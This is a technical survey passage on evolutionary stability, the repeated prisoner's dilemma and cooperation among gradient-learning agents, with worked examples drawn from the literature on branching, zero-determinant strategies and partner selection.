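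Eshel, Motro and Sansone (1997), in *Continuous stability and evolutionary convergence*, modelled evolution as a random process with small mutations. They found that when a strategy is a single number, long-term stability is equivalent to continuous stability for virtually any distribution of mutations. They warned that this may not hold when strategies have several dimensions.

Cressman and colleagues give an example with two numbers, in which a mutant earns

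−y₁² − y₂² + ¼y₁x₂ + 4y₂x₁.

If mutations in the two numbers are independent, adaptive dynamics lead to zero. If their correlation is above 16/17, or about 0.94, the population moves away from it. Neural networks can create the same kind of correlation, because changing one parameter may alter several aspects of behaviour at once. Two developers using gradient ascent in the same game could therefore get different results if their networks represent the strategies differently.

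### Branching, and what an average conceals

With a = −1 and k = −3, self-play approaches zero, where every mutant does better than the residents. Self-play stops there because payoff against the residents is at a minimum, and the gradient is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum.

A population with mutants would not stop at zero, because mutants on both sides of zero invade and coexist, each doing well against the other. If half the population is at y and half at −y, the average strategy is zero and everyone earns y², so both groups gain by moving further out. Biologists call this evolutionary branching. Here the groups end up at −1 and 1.

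Investing in a shared project can lead to the same split. *On the importance of evolving phenotype distributions on evolutionary diversification* (2021) studies branching in continuous snowdrift games, where two agents both benefit from their total investment but each agent's own investment reduces its payoff. For example, suppose a total investment of s adds 12s − 1.5s² to each agent's payoff, and investing z subtracts 11z − 2.5z² from the investor's payoff, with z between 0 and 2. This game is the case a = −1 and k = −3, with strategies measured as distances from an investment of 1.

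If everyone invests 1, everyone earns 9.5. A mutant that invests either 0 or 2 earns 10.5, so the population splits. Once half invest nothing and half invest 2, both groups average 9, so everyone is worse off, although each step towards the split benefited the agent that took it. Self-play would settle at 1 and not reveal the split.

Cressman and colleagues object that adaptive dynamics describe how the average strategy moves but not how widely strategies are spread. They derive equations for both when a population follows the replicator equation and its strategies have a normal distribution. In this family, the mean m and variance V obey

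m′ = (k − 2a)Vm,
V′ = −2aV².

Suppose a = −1, k = −3, strategies have no limits, and the mean and standard deviation both start at 0.1. After 40 units of time, the mean has fallen to 0.045 while the standard deviation has risen to 0.22. Someone who watched only the mean would conclude that the population was settling at zero.

A policy that outputs one fixed number cannot spread out like this. But a policy that randomises with mean m and standard deviation s earns −a(m² + s²) + kxm on average. If it also learns s, then s grows when a is negative and shrinks when a is positive. Learning s can therefore reveal that nearby mutants would do better.

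Branching can also begin suddenly. If k = −3 and a drops from slightly above zero to slightly below it, a population that had stayed at zero splits, and its halves eventually reach −1 and 1. In *The transition from evolutionary stability to branching*, Dercole, Della Rossa and Landi (2016) analyse such transitions in ecological models. They find that the population moves to a distant state that was already viable before the change but unreachable from the ESS. They propose weak resistance to mutants as an early warning.

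### When two learners leave and three stay

With a = 1 and k = −3, the strategy zero resists every mutant, and self-play approaches it quickly. But two independent learners that start at 0.1 and 0.09 move apart. After about 5.3 units of time, they reach opposite ends of the range, where each earns 2, compared with 0 if both played zero.

Zero against zero is a strict Nash equilibrium here, and in games with a finite list of actions, strict equilibria attract independent learners. A slight change in the opponent's behaviour leaves the same action best in those games, but changes the best reply when strategies are continuous. When a is positive, the best reply to x is kx/(2a), which here is −1.5x, so each agent's best reply is further from zero than its opponent's strategy. As Milchtaich notes, a CSS requires only that the best reply's slope be below 1, while convergence between separate players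 requires the slope's absolute value to be below 1.

Adding a learner can restore stability. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues describe populations in which each agent follows its average gradient against all the others. With n agents, differences between them change at the rate −2a − k/(n − 1). For a = 1 and k = −3, the rate is +1 with two agents but −0.5 with three, so three learners converge to zero. As n grows, the condition for convergence approaches that for a CSS. The CSS concept is therefore a better fit for a large group of gradient learners that all play one another than for a pair.

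### Can wider search find the distant mutants?

One reply is that real learners explore and sometimes make large updates, and that developers restart training from different points. All three can uncover mutants that small steps along a local gradient would miss.

For example, suppose strategies range from −2 to 2 and strategy y earns y⁴ − y² whatever the opponent does. Zero earns more than any other strategy between −1 and 1, but a mutant at 2 earns 12. Exact gradient ascent that starts at zero never moves. If the learner adds normally distributed noise to its strategy, it tries something more than 1 away from zero about once in 1.7 million plays when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, and about once in 22 plays when the standard deviation is 0.5.

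Noise also changes the gradient, because the learner now climbs its average payoff over the strategies it tries. Once the noise's standard deviation exceeds about 0.41, zero is no longer even a local maximum of that average, and the learner moves away from it. Restarts also work, because gradient ascent reaches −2 or 2 from about 65% of the starting points in the range.

The restarted learner's opponent also determines what the restart tests. Training a new policy against a frozen copy of the old one tests whether a mutant can invade. Restarting self-play changes both players, so it shows which strategies have large basins of attraction but not which resist invasion.

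Training against earlier versions can combine the two tests. In fictitious self-play, as Lechon-Alonso and colleagues call it, a policy follows its average gradient against all its past versions. In the quadratic family, the policy then settles at zero only if a is positive and k is less than 2a, the conditions for a CSS. When a = −1 and k = −3, the policy leaves zero because its past versions stay fixed while it moves.

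Wider search does not make an inaccessible ESS reachable. Suppose a self-play policy searches perfectly and jumps to the best reply to its current strategy at every update. With a = 1 and k = 3, each jump multiplies its distance from zero by 1.5, so a policy that starts at 0.01 reaches the end of the range in 12 jumps. If k is −3 instead, each jump multiplies the strategy by −1.5, so the policy swings from side to side and moves away from an ESS that small steps would have reached.

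If learners search widely enough, a strategy that fails the ESS test because a distant mutant can beat it is therefore unlikely to last. But passing the test still doesn't ensure that learners will reach a strategy or stay there. The first prediction also depends on learners finding the mutant. If a successful mutant needs ten parameters to change together, and a random trial has a one-in-ten chance of getting each one right, only one trial in ten billion will find it on average.

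## Is any strategy evolutionarily stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma?

If players never make mistakes, no strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma is an ESS. Many strategies do at least as well as any rare mutant, but for each of them some mutants do equally well, so selection can't remove those mutants. They can spread by chance, which can then give other mutants an advantage. If players do make mistakes, some strategies become stable, including always defecting and some forms of conditional cooperation.

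Players who know which round is the last have no reason to cooperate in it, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Most models avoid this by assuming that the game continues after each round with probability δ, so it lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. The examples below use the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. Unless an example gives a length, the game is long enough that the first few rounds hardly affect the average payoff per round.

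| Payoff per round to the row player | against TFT | against ALLC | against ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| ALLC | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| ALLD | 0 | 3 | 0 |

### Many equilibria and no ESS

Repetition makes cooperation possible because players can punish a defection in later rounds. A defector earns 3 in the first round against TFT and nothing after that, while another TFT player earns 2 in every round. TFT is therefore a best reply to itself if δ is at least c/b, which is one third here.

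The same threat can support almost any other arrangement. For example, two players might cooperate only every tenth round and defect forever once either breaks the pattern. Each earns an average of just 0.2 per round, but neither gains by deviating if δ is above about 0.9. The folk theorem generalises this result. If δ is high enough, any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives both players more than mutual defection can arise in a Nash equilibrium.

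None of these equilibria gives an ESS, because a strategy must specify a move after every possible history, but a population in which everyone uses it produces only one history. A mutant that differs from the residents only after other histories behaves exactly as they do. It earns the same payoff as a resident against both residents and other mutants, so both ESS conditions fail. ALLC is such a mutant in a population of TFT players, as is suspicious tit-for-tat (STFT), which defects in the first round and then copies its opponent, in a population of defectors.

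In *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) argued that these ties undermine Robert Axelrod's influential conclusion that reciprocal strategies are evolutionarily stable. Their argument uses two mutants at once. Suppose mutation keeps a few STFT players in a population of TFT players. When the two strategies meet, they take turns defecting, and each earns 1 per round. Tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, ignores STFT's first defection and earns 2 per round against both STFT and TFT. It therefore does better overall than TFT and spreads. Once it is common, a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating never provokes it and earns 2.5 per round.

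This works against any pure strategy if the game is long enough. One mutant departs from the residents' usual pattern and then rewards whichever response the residents do not give. A second mutant gives that response but otherwise plays like the residents, so it earns more than they do. In 1989 Farrell and Ware extended the result to finite mixtures of pure strategies in *Evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma*. The result still holds because the strategies in a finite mixture give only a finite number of responses, and a long game allows others.

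The argument shows that a suitable pair of mutants exists, but that pair may not appear. If most of the rare mutants were ALLD instead of STFT, tit-for-two-tats would do slightly worse than TFT, because ALLD exploits it for one more round.

### What mistakes change

Boyd replied to this result in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989). If players sometimes make the wrong move, every history sometimes occurs, so a mutant that responds differently to any history will eventually earn a different payoff. Boyd showed that a pure strategy can then be evolutionarily stable if it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. ALLD meets this condition. The STFT mutant now earns slightly less than ALLD in a population of defectors, because it cooperates after they cooperate by accident.

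TFT does not meet the condition. When two TFT players meet and one defects by mistake, retaliating starts a run of alternating defections that averages 1 per round, while forgiving the mistake restores mutual cooperation, which earns 2. GTFT with q = ½ fails for a similar reason. Cooperating with a GTFT player lowers one's payoff by 1 but adds an expected 3 × ½ = 1.5 in return. Forgiving every mistake is therefore better, and ALLC does slightly better than GTFT against a GTFT player.

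Boyd found that a modified version of TFT does pass. *The logic of contrition* analyses a strategy of this kind, contrite tit-for-tat, which keeps track of whether each player is in good standing. A player who defects by mistake loses good standing and accepts one round of retaliation without defecting in return, after which both players cooperate again. But this only works if the players agree on what happened. If one wrongly believes the other defected, each sees the other's retaliation as unprovoked, and they take turns punishing each other as two TFT players would.

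Win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, repeats its last move after earning 3 or 2 and changes it after earning 0 or −1. If one of two Pavlov players defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift …*, point out that Pavlov has a second advantage because it exploits unconditional cooperators (ALLC). After defecting by mistake against ALLC, Pavlov earns 3 and keeps defecting until the next mistake. An ALLC mutant therefore averages 0.5 against Pavlov players, who earn almost 2 with one another, and cannot drift in. A defector earns 3 in every other round against Pavlov, an average of 1.5, which is also too little to invade. If b were less than 2c, defectors would do better than the Pavlov residents.

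Mistakes therefore remove the ties, but the differences that replace them may be very small. If one move in 1,000 is a mistake, an STFT mutant in a population of defectors loses only about 0.001 per round. In a small population, chance can easily outweigh a disadvantage of that size.

### Indirect invasion

In a finite population, a mutant that does only as well as the residents can become common through random drift alone. Van Veelen calls the process an indirect invasion if the first mutant's spread gives a second mutant a selective advantage.

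ALLD can invade TFT indirectly, after ALLC has spread by drift. Everyone earns 2 in a population that contains only TFT and ALLC, so their shares can drift. If x is the share of TFT, a rare defector earns 3 from each ALLC player and nothing from TFT players, for an average of 3(1 − x). This is more than 2 once x falls below one third. In a population of N agents, the chance that ALLC drifts from a single mutant to two thirds of the population is 1.5/N. That chance is small, but it recurs with each new mutant.

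Cooperation can survive a successful invasion by defectors. In a very large population that follows the replicator equation, defectors gain at the expense of ALLC, but the share of TFT never falls. It changes at the rate 2x²y, where x is the share of TFT and y is the share of ALLD. If drift has reduced TFT to 20%, defectors spread for a while, but TFT spreads too, and the defectors disappear once too few unconditional cooperators are left to exploit. Defection lasts only if drift removes nearly all the TFT players or the game is short. When only TFT and ALLD are left, TFT recovers from a share above 0.5% if games average 100 rounds, but needs more than 17% if they average four.

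A population can also escape defection. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe one route, which starts with STFT drifting into a population of defectors. A strategy that cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its opponent can establish cooperation with STFT, and a defector can exploit it only in those two rounds. If games last four rounds on average, this strategy can invade once STFT makes up about 26% of the population.

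García and van Veelen (2016), in *In and out of equilibrium I*, proved that every equilibrium of the repeated game has such a path out of it if δ is high enough. They also simulated populations whose strategies were finite automata, which move between states in response to the opponent's moves. Mutations could add, delete or change states, so any automaton could eventually appear. Indirect invasions accounted for over 80% of the exits from equilibrium in populations of more than 500 agents, and for up to 100% in populations of 1,000.

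García and van Veelen conclude that cleverer strategies would not end the instability, because the proof covers every deterministic strategy, even those no computer could run. They think levels of cooperation depend more on which mutants tend to appear. Their conclusion does not contradict Boyd's, because their players make no mistakes.

### Cycles under rare mutation

*Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2005) studied finite populations with only the strategies ALLD, TFT and ALLC. Although ALLD was the only strict Nash equilibrium, the population kept cycling from ALLD to TFT to ALLC and back. In the long run, it could spend almost all of its time at TFT.

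A calculation for 100 agents shows how this can happen. Suppose each agent copies a randomly chosen agent with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is how much more the other agent earns per round. If mutations are very rare, each mutant either takes over or dies out before the next one appears. The population is then nearly always uniform, and the time it spends at each strategy depends on how easily mutants replace that strategy.

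| Residents | Mutant that replaces them | Chance of takeover, no mistakes | Chance of takeover, rare mistakes | Time at this strategy, no mistakes | Time at this strategy, rare mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | TFT | 10% | 7% | 9% | 81% |
| TFT | ALLC | 1% | 63% | 90% | 10% |
| ALLC | ALLD | 64% | 64% | 1% | 9% |

Without mistakes, the population stays at TFT for a long time because only drift can replace it. With rare mistakes and a very long game, two TFT players earn only 1 per round, so ALLC takes over quickly and defectors soon follow. The same cycle then produces mostly defection. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, which also includes mistakes, reports that TFT has a 1.3% chance of taking over from ALLD in a population of 100 agents, barely above the 1% for a neutral mutant.

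The three-strategy model leaves out GTFT, which handles mistakes better. Imhof and Nowak (2010), in *Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Direct Reciprocity*, allowed every reactive strategy. In their model, a mutant can come from anywhere in the strategy space, and its chance of replacing the residents is the probability that a single copy would take over a finite population. By removing particular strategies, they found that TFT helped cooperation emerge only a little, while ALLC did much to bring defection back. Mutants that can appear anywhere matter for escaping defection, since a gradient learner surrounded by near-defectors would only learn to cooperate less.

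Cycles can also occur in infinite populations. Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2015) used replicator-mutator dynamics for ALLC, ALLD and TFT, and subtracted a small amount from TFT players' payoffs because their strategy is more complex. At some mutation rates, the strategies' shares settle into a permanent cycle, even if the only mutation is from one strategy to one other. At other settings the equations predict a steady mix, but Bladon, Galla and McKane (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation*, showed that random fluctuations in a finite population can still produce fairly regular swings around it. *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning* (2011) describes similar cycles among learning agents.

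Cycles can appear even when players know the number of rounds and the only equilibrium outcome is defection from the start. Lindgren and Verendel (2013), in *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, added two kinds of strategies to a set of conditional cooperators. "Convincers" cooperate in the first two rounds regardless of what the other player does, and "followers" start by defecting but respond to an offer of cooperation. Without these additions, the population settled near full defection when mutation was rare enough, but with them it cycled for many payoff values, even at extremely low mutation rates. Followers tie with pure defectors, so mutation can make followers common enough for convincers to gain.

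### Extortion and generosity

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered zero-determinant strategies, which are memory-one strategies that fix a linear relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the opponent does. McAvoy and Nowak (2019) explain in *Reactive Learning Strategies for Iterated Games* that all the possible payoff pairs against such a strategy lie on a line, whereas most strategies let an opponent bring about a wider range of pairs.

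The method uses the fact that a player's chance of cooperating cannot keep rising or falling forever, so its changes from round to round average to zero in the long run. Suppose a player makes each change proportional to its own payoff in that round minus twice the opponent's. This difference must then also average to zero, so the player earns, on average, exactly twice as much as the opponent.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the difference is −2 after mutual cooperation, −7 if only the opponent defected, 5 if only the player defected, and 0 after mutual defection. Changing the chance of cooperation by a tenth of these amounts gives probabilities of 0.8, 0.3, 0.5 and 0. Against this extortion strategy, ALLC earns 1.14 per round and the extortioner earns 2.29. An opponent who always defects earns nothing, so an opponent who adapts does best by cooperating fully, even though the extortioner earns more.

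Extortion works poorly in a population because extortioners also meet each other. Two extortioners can each earn twice as much as the other only if both earn zero. An ALLC mutant among them earns 1.14 while the residents earn nothing, so it spreads. If only these two strategies are present, the population settles at 80% ALLC and 20% extortioners. In 2013, Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze showed that extortion does not last in evolving populations unless extortioners can recognise one another and treat each other differently. Extortion can still help end defection, because extortioners tie with ALLD and can drift into a population of defectors.

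A generous zero-determinant strategy uses the payoff from mutual cooperation, 2, as its baseline instead of the payoff from mutual defection. If the opponent earns less than 2, the generous player falls short of 2 by some multiple of the opponent's shortfall. If that multiple is two, the generous player can cooperate with probabilities 1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.2 after the same four outcomes. A defector earns more than the generous player when they meet, but still only 0.86, while two generous players earn 2 each.

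No mutant can do better against such a player than the residents do. If an opponent earned more than 2, the generous player would earn even more, which is impossible because the two payoffs add up to at most 4. GTFT with q = ½ belongs to this family, with a multiple of five. Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin found in 2013 that generous strategies resist replacement in all but the smallest populations, and can replace any uncooperative zero-determinant strategy. But when players make no mistakes, ALLC still ties with these generous strategies and can drift in.

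### Repeated play with restarts

In *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) obtain stable cooperation by changing both the game and the set of strategies. Each agent commits to a sequence of m moves and repeats the last move indefinitely. If two partners' moves ever differ, both restart their sequences.

Immediate cooperation fails because a defector earns 3 in the first round, triggers a restart, and earns 3 again. If everyone defects once and then cooperates, a player who defects in the second round earns 0, 3, 0, 3 and so on, an average of 1.5, compared with nearly 2 for continuing to cooperate. Restarting lowers the player's payoff because it repeats the initial round of defection, which Russell and colleagues call a hazing period. If players value future rounds almost as much as the present one, the hazing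 period has to last c/(b − c) rounds, rounded down, plus one.

With b = 3, c = 1 and m = 7, there are 33 stable sequences, and all but one end in cooperation. They are strict equilibria, so replicator dynamics return to them after small disturbances. In this example, full defection attracts at most about 8% of starting populations, and that share shrinks towards zero as the sequences get longer. But in simulations with 100,000 starting points, the basin of attraction of the most cooperative stable sequence also shrank as m grew, and sequences with longer hazing periods had the largest basins.

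This result does not conflict with the theorems that rule out an ESS, because no two strategies in the restricted set tie. If two sequences differ, partners who use them will at some point make different moves and restart. Agents cannot choose how to respond to a disagreement, so no mutant can differ from the residents only in a response that the residents never use. Russell and colleagues suggest letting agents learn when to restart, which could make such mutants possible again.

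### Weaker forms of stability that still give predictions

A strategy is neutrally stable if no rare mutant does better, though some may do equally well. This rules out ALLC, the extortion strategy above, and GTFT with q above two thirds, since a defector earns 3q against GTFT. It leaves infinitely many strategies at all levels of cooperation, so it is little help in predicting which one a population will use. But it can help a designer who chooses a population's starting strategy. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) looks for "partner" strategies, which never defect first and make full cooperation a best reply. It finds that such strategies can work even if the opponent remembers more rounds.

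Requiring a strategy to be stable when players make mistakes gives more definite predictions for a given kind of mistake. For example, this favours contrite tit-for-tat over TFT if players only make the wrong move by accident, but not if they also misread each other's moves. Both cooperation and defection remain possible outcomes.

Even when no strategy lasts, the time a population spends near each one gives a prediction. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe, 2023) simulated populations that copied successful reactive strategies. Nearly all the recorded strategies were close either to ALLD or to strategies that always reward cooperation and sometimes forgive defection. Agents cooperated 52% of the time when b/c was 3 and 98% when it was 10. When agents compared only the payoffs from their last round, these figures fell to 37% and 51%. A defector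 that happened to exploit someone in that round looked successful, so defectors could invade strategies that forgave more than half of all defections.

These predictions also depend on the mutation rate. Most of the calculations assume mutation is extremely rare, but *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) finds more cooperation at intermediate rates, when several strategies are present at once and defectors regularly meet agents that reciprocate.

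## Do gradient learners reach the cooperative strategies that evolutionary theory favours?

Gradient learners sometimes reach generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) or win-stay, lose-shift, but we can't use an invasion test to predict when they will. In simulations, the outcome depends on how many partners each agent learns from, how much the agents' learning rates differ and how noisy their updates are. One population of learners settled close to a version of GTFT that defectors can invade.

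### When it pays to cooperate more

Suppose two players with reactive strategies play the repeated donation game for a long time, and let x₁ and x₂ be the fractions of rounds in which they cooperate. Player 2 cooperates with probability p₂ after player 1 cooperates and q₂ after player 1 defects, so

x₂ = q₂ + r₂x₁,

where r₂ = p₂ − q₂ is player 2's degree of reciprocity. It is 1 for TFT and 0 for both ALLD and ALLC. Player 1 earns bx₂ − cx₁ per round, which equals

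bq₂ + (br₂ − c)x₁.

Raising either of player 1's probabilities raises x₁. As Wolfe and Plotkin point out, player 1 therefore gains by cooperating more if r₂ is above c/b and by cooperating less if r₂ is below it. Player 1's strategy affects only the strength of this incentive.

The current level of cooperation therefore predicts poorly what learners will do next. Two ALLC players always cooperate, but they have r = 0, so both learn to defect. Two TFT players who are cooperating have r = 1 and keep cooperating.

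Fujimoto and Kaneko (2019), in *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated pairs of such learners from 10,000 starting points. They found that mutual cooperation and mutual defection are the only possible outcomes if defecting gains no more against a cooperator than against a defector, as in the donation game. With prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. Some of these pairs settled into lasting exploitation, in which one player cooperated less and earned more, yet the other couldn't improve its payoff by adjusting its strategy.

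### From defection to generosity

Wolfe and Plotkin put 2,500 reactive learners in one population, with b = 1, c = ½ and all probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999. They spread the starting strategies evenly over the square of possible values. At each step, every agent calculated the exact gradient of its average payoff against the whole population, and all agents updated their strategies at the same time. They ran one version in which every agent had a learning rate of 0.2 and another in which each agent kept its own rate, drawn at random between 0.01 and 0.39.

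With equal rates, the population ended at ALLD and earned almost nothing. With varied rates, it approached GTFT with q close to ½, where agents earn about 0.499, almost as much as they would under full cooperation. The population with varied rates went through four stages.

At the start, the average degree of reciprocity is zero, so every agent gains by lowering both p and q. The fast learners soon become defectors, which cooperate in only one move in a thousand. An agent uses p only after its opponent has cooperated, so in a population of defectors q falls 999 times as fast as p. A slow learner that started with a high p still has most of it by the time the others defect. After that it loses little except its forgiveness (q), so it ends up close to TFT.

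**Everyone is unforgiving.** All agents now have q = 0.001, and only p changes, very slowly. More agents are at ALLD than in the equal-rate population, but some have a higher p than any agent there. These agents strongly affect one another, because one extra cooperative move between them can start a long run of mutual cooperation. For an agent with r = 0.9, Wolfe and Plotkin's gradient formula gives one partner with r = 0.9 as much influence on p as 42 defectors. A small minority of reciprocators can therefore become more reciprocal even when most of their partners are defectors.

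**Reciprocators become generous first, and defectors then learn to cooperate.** Agents near TFT started to forgive before any defector changed its strategy. This matters because a defector has little reason to raise p if nobody ever cooperates with it. By the same formula, one TFT player offsets the effect of only two other defectors on a defector's p, but a TFT player that starts to forgive a fifth of all defections offsets the effect of about 120. By step 5,800, every agent had p = 0.999, and average forgiveness was 0.41.

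As average forgiveness approaches ½, agents begin to gain by exploiting it, and several lower p. The others respond by forgiving less, and the exploiters rejoin the rest of the population, except for one that was still apart after 25,000 steps. Wolfe and Plotkin then followed a weighted sample of 125 agents for another ten billion updates, with learning rates 100 times as high, and the sample moved steadily closer to GTFT.

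Two further experiments show that the outcome is decided by the start of the unforgiving stage. When Wolfe and Plotkin gave all agents in the varied-rate population the same low learning rate at that point, the population still reached GTFT. When they instead gave varied rates to the equal-rate population, it still ended at ALLD. Variation in learning rates therefore matters mainly because it preserves some highly reciprocal agents until forgiveness has collapsed.

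The result also depends on the payoffs and the size of the population. Agents need less variation in learning rates to reach cooperation when b/c is higher, but at the lowest ratios no amount of variation is enough. At a given setting, populations of 1,000 almost always had the same outcome, while populations of ten often had mixed results.

### What can be proved about the unforgiving stage

Wolfe and Plotkin's first theorem covers populations in which every agent's q starts and stays at its minimum. If the average of (br − c)(1 + r) over the population is positive, all agents reach TFT in a finite number of steps, whatever their learning rates. This average has the same sign as the gradient for an agent at ALLD. If it is positive, every other agent's gradient is positive too, because more reciprocal agents are more strongly influenced by reciprocal opponents. All agents then become more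 reciprocal, which raises the average further.

With b = 1 and c = ½, the population goes to TFT if the average of r² plus half the average of r exceeds ½. For a given average r, variation between agents raises this sum because r is squared. If every agent has r = 0.45, the sum is 0.43 and the population goes to ALLD. If 45% of agents are at TFT and 55% at ALLD, the average r is still 0.45, but the sum is about 0.68 and the population goes to TFT.

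The theorem also guarantees ALLD if an upper bound on every agent's gradient is negative, because all agents then keep moving towards defection. This part doesn't require q to stay fixed. The equal-rate population met the condition for ALLD by step 1,900. The varied-rate population began to forgive before it met the condition for TFT, so only simulations support the cooperative outcome.

### A resting point that defectors can invade

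The second theorem shows that when every agent has p = 0.999, q can stop changing for all of them only if they all have q = 1 − c/b − 0.001, which is 0.499 here. At this value r is exactly c/b, so the factor br − c is zero and every strategy earns 0.499 per round against this version of GTFT.

Every mutant therefore ties against the residents, and the second ESS condition decides whether it can invade.

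| Payoff to the row player | against GTFT | against ALLD |
|---|---|---|
| GTFT | 0.499 | −0.249 |
| ALLD | 0.499 | 0.0005 |

ALLD does better against ALLD than GTFT does, so GTFT is not an ESS, or even neutrally stable. Under the replicator equation, any mixture of just these two strategies evolves to all ALLD, though slowly while defectors are rare. A slightly less forgiving GTFT would keep defectors out. But its r would be above c/b, so gradient learners would gain by forgiving more, until defectors could invade.

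GTFT is not locally stable under gradient learning either. If every agent becomes slightly more forgiving, r falls below c/b and all of them gain by cooperating less. Wolfe and Plotkin prove that the agents never return to GTFT if they have equal learning rates and take small enough steps. In a simulation with 250 agents, raising every agent's q by one millionth sent a population with equal learning rates to the unforgiving stage and then to ALLD. A population with varied learning rates also moved away from GTFT, but it later recovered because its slow learners had kept a high p.

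Wolfe and Plotkin repeated the test with random disturbances in 500 populations with equal learning rates and 500 with varied rates. They shifted the strategies of between 1% and 100% of the agents by up to 0.01 in random directions. Every agent returned to p = 0.999 in the populations with varied rates, while none did in those with equal rates. These disturbances were too small to show what would happen if a group of agents suddenly switched to ALLD. However, the original varied-rate population had recovered after many of its agents reached ALLD.

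Under imitation with mutation, populations instead keep cycling between cooperation and defection. An invasion test cannot distinguish these cases because it holds the residents' strategy fixed, whereas gradient learners' recovery depends on how fast each agent responds.

### Many partners and noisy updates

Gradient learners with equal learning rates can also reach cooperation. McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021), in *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, simulated 1,000 agents with memory-one strategies and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. After each long game, both players took one gradient step against the partner they had just played. When agents kept the same partner, most pairs ended in mutual defection, and the average payoff was slightly above 1. When agents got a new random partner before each step, the average payoff first fell, then rose to 3, the payoff from mutual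 cooperation.

Differences in payoffs and starting strategies could explain why these agents cooperated and Wolfe and Plotkin's equal-rate agents did not. In this game, cooperating with a defector lowers a player's payoff by 1, and getting the defector to cooperate raises it by 4. Two reactive players who rarely cooperate therefore gain by cooperating more if r is above ¼, compared with ½ in Wolfe and Plotkin's game. McAvoy and colleagues also started most agents with probabilities near 0 or 1, so more of them were close to TFT, although evenly spread starting probabilities gave similar results.

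Meeting one partner at a time matters too. When an agent at ALLD meets another defector, it can't lower its cooperation, so the meeting doesn't change its strategy. In Wolfe and Plotkin's model, the effect of the defectors offsets that of the reciprocators before the agent changes its strategy. They attribute the earlier result to these brief encounters, but their finding that a higher b/c makes cooperation easier suggests that the payoffs also contributed.

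Having more partners does not always help. In one game that McAvoy and colleagues tested, two players earn 3 and 2 if they choose different actions, but only 1 or 0 each if they choose the same one. Fixed pairs quickly learned to take different roles, as two hawk-dove learners do, but agents with changing partners found this difficult.

Random noise can have the same effect as variation in learning rates. When Wolfe and Plotkin added a small random change to every update, a population with equal rates also ended near GTFT. But noise didn't help isolated pairs. Of 1,000 such pairs with noise, 98.9% ended up cooperating less than 5% of the time.

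Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, found that noise did help pairs of another kind of learner cooperate. Their agents used a method similar to Q-learning and kept separate estimates of each action's value for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Except when exploring, an agent chose the action with the higher estimated value.

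With little exploration, only three strategies can be stable when both agents use them: ALLD, win-stay-lose-shift, and a strategy that cooperates only after mutual cooperation. TFT is not among them. In the donation game, defecting against win-stay-lose-shift gains c but loses b − c in the next round, when both agents defect. Win-stay-lose-shift is therefore stable if δ(b − c) > c, where δ is the weight that agents give to the next round.

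When the agents updated from exact averages, at most 40–50% of starting points led to win-stay, lose-shift. When they updated from batches of 2,048 or 4,096 rounds, which made their estimates noisy, more than 80% did. The number of pairs using each of the other two strategies rose and then fell, so Barfuss and Meylahn suggest, without proof, that noise dislodges learners from those strategies more easily than from win-stay, lose-shift. They also think a well-known experiment from the 1990s found little cooperation between Q-learners because training was too short and the agents explored too little.

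One likely reason Wolfe and Plotkin's noisy pairs behaved differently is that their learners could use only reactive strategies, which don't include win-stay, lose-shift.

### Leaving a partner who defects

Agents can also learn to cooperate without reciprocating if they can leave their partners. In Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, each agent has a single probability of cooperating and learns by softmax policy gradient. In the simplest version, an agent plays two rounds of the donation game. It keeps its first partner for the second round if both cooperated, and otherwise gets a random new one.

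Let μ be the average probability of cooperating in the population. An agent that defects in the first round gets a new partner, who cooperates with probability μ on average. An agent that cooperates is more likely to keep a partner with a high probability of cooperating than one with a low probability. This raises its second partner's expected cooperation by the variance of the probabilities in the population. Since cooperating costs c in each round, the total incentive to cooperate is

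b × variance − 2c.

If all agents have the same strategy, the variance is zero and keeping a partner has no value. The variance of numbers between 0 and 1 is at most ¼, so cooperation in the two-round game requires b > 8c. The paper gives 4c, but its formula implies 8c. More rounds make cooperation easier. If agents always stay with their partners, or always switch, the whole population learns to defect.

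A rule that keeps partners together only if both defected gives the same incentive over two rounds, because a defector risks being stuck with another defector, while a cooperator always gets a new partner.

In their simulations, Russell and colleagues used b = 3 and c = 0.1, so the variance has to exceed 0.067. They started one population with a variance of 0.05, yet a cooperative group still formed alongside a defecting one. Chance probably pushed the agents' strategies further apart during training. In another simulation, all agents started with a 50% probability of cooperating, and a cooperative group formed only when the learning rate was high enough for chance to push their strategies apart.

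### A folk theorem for learners

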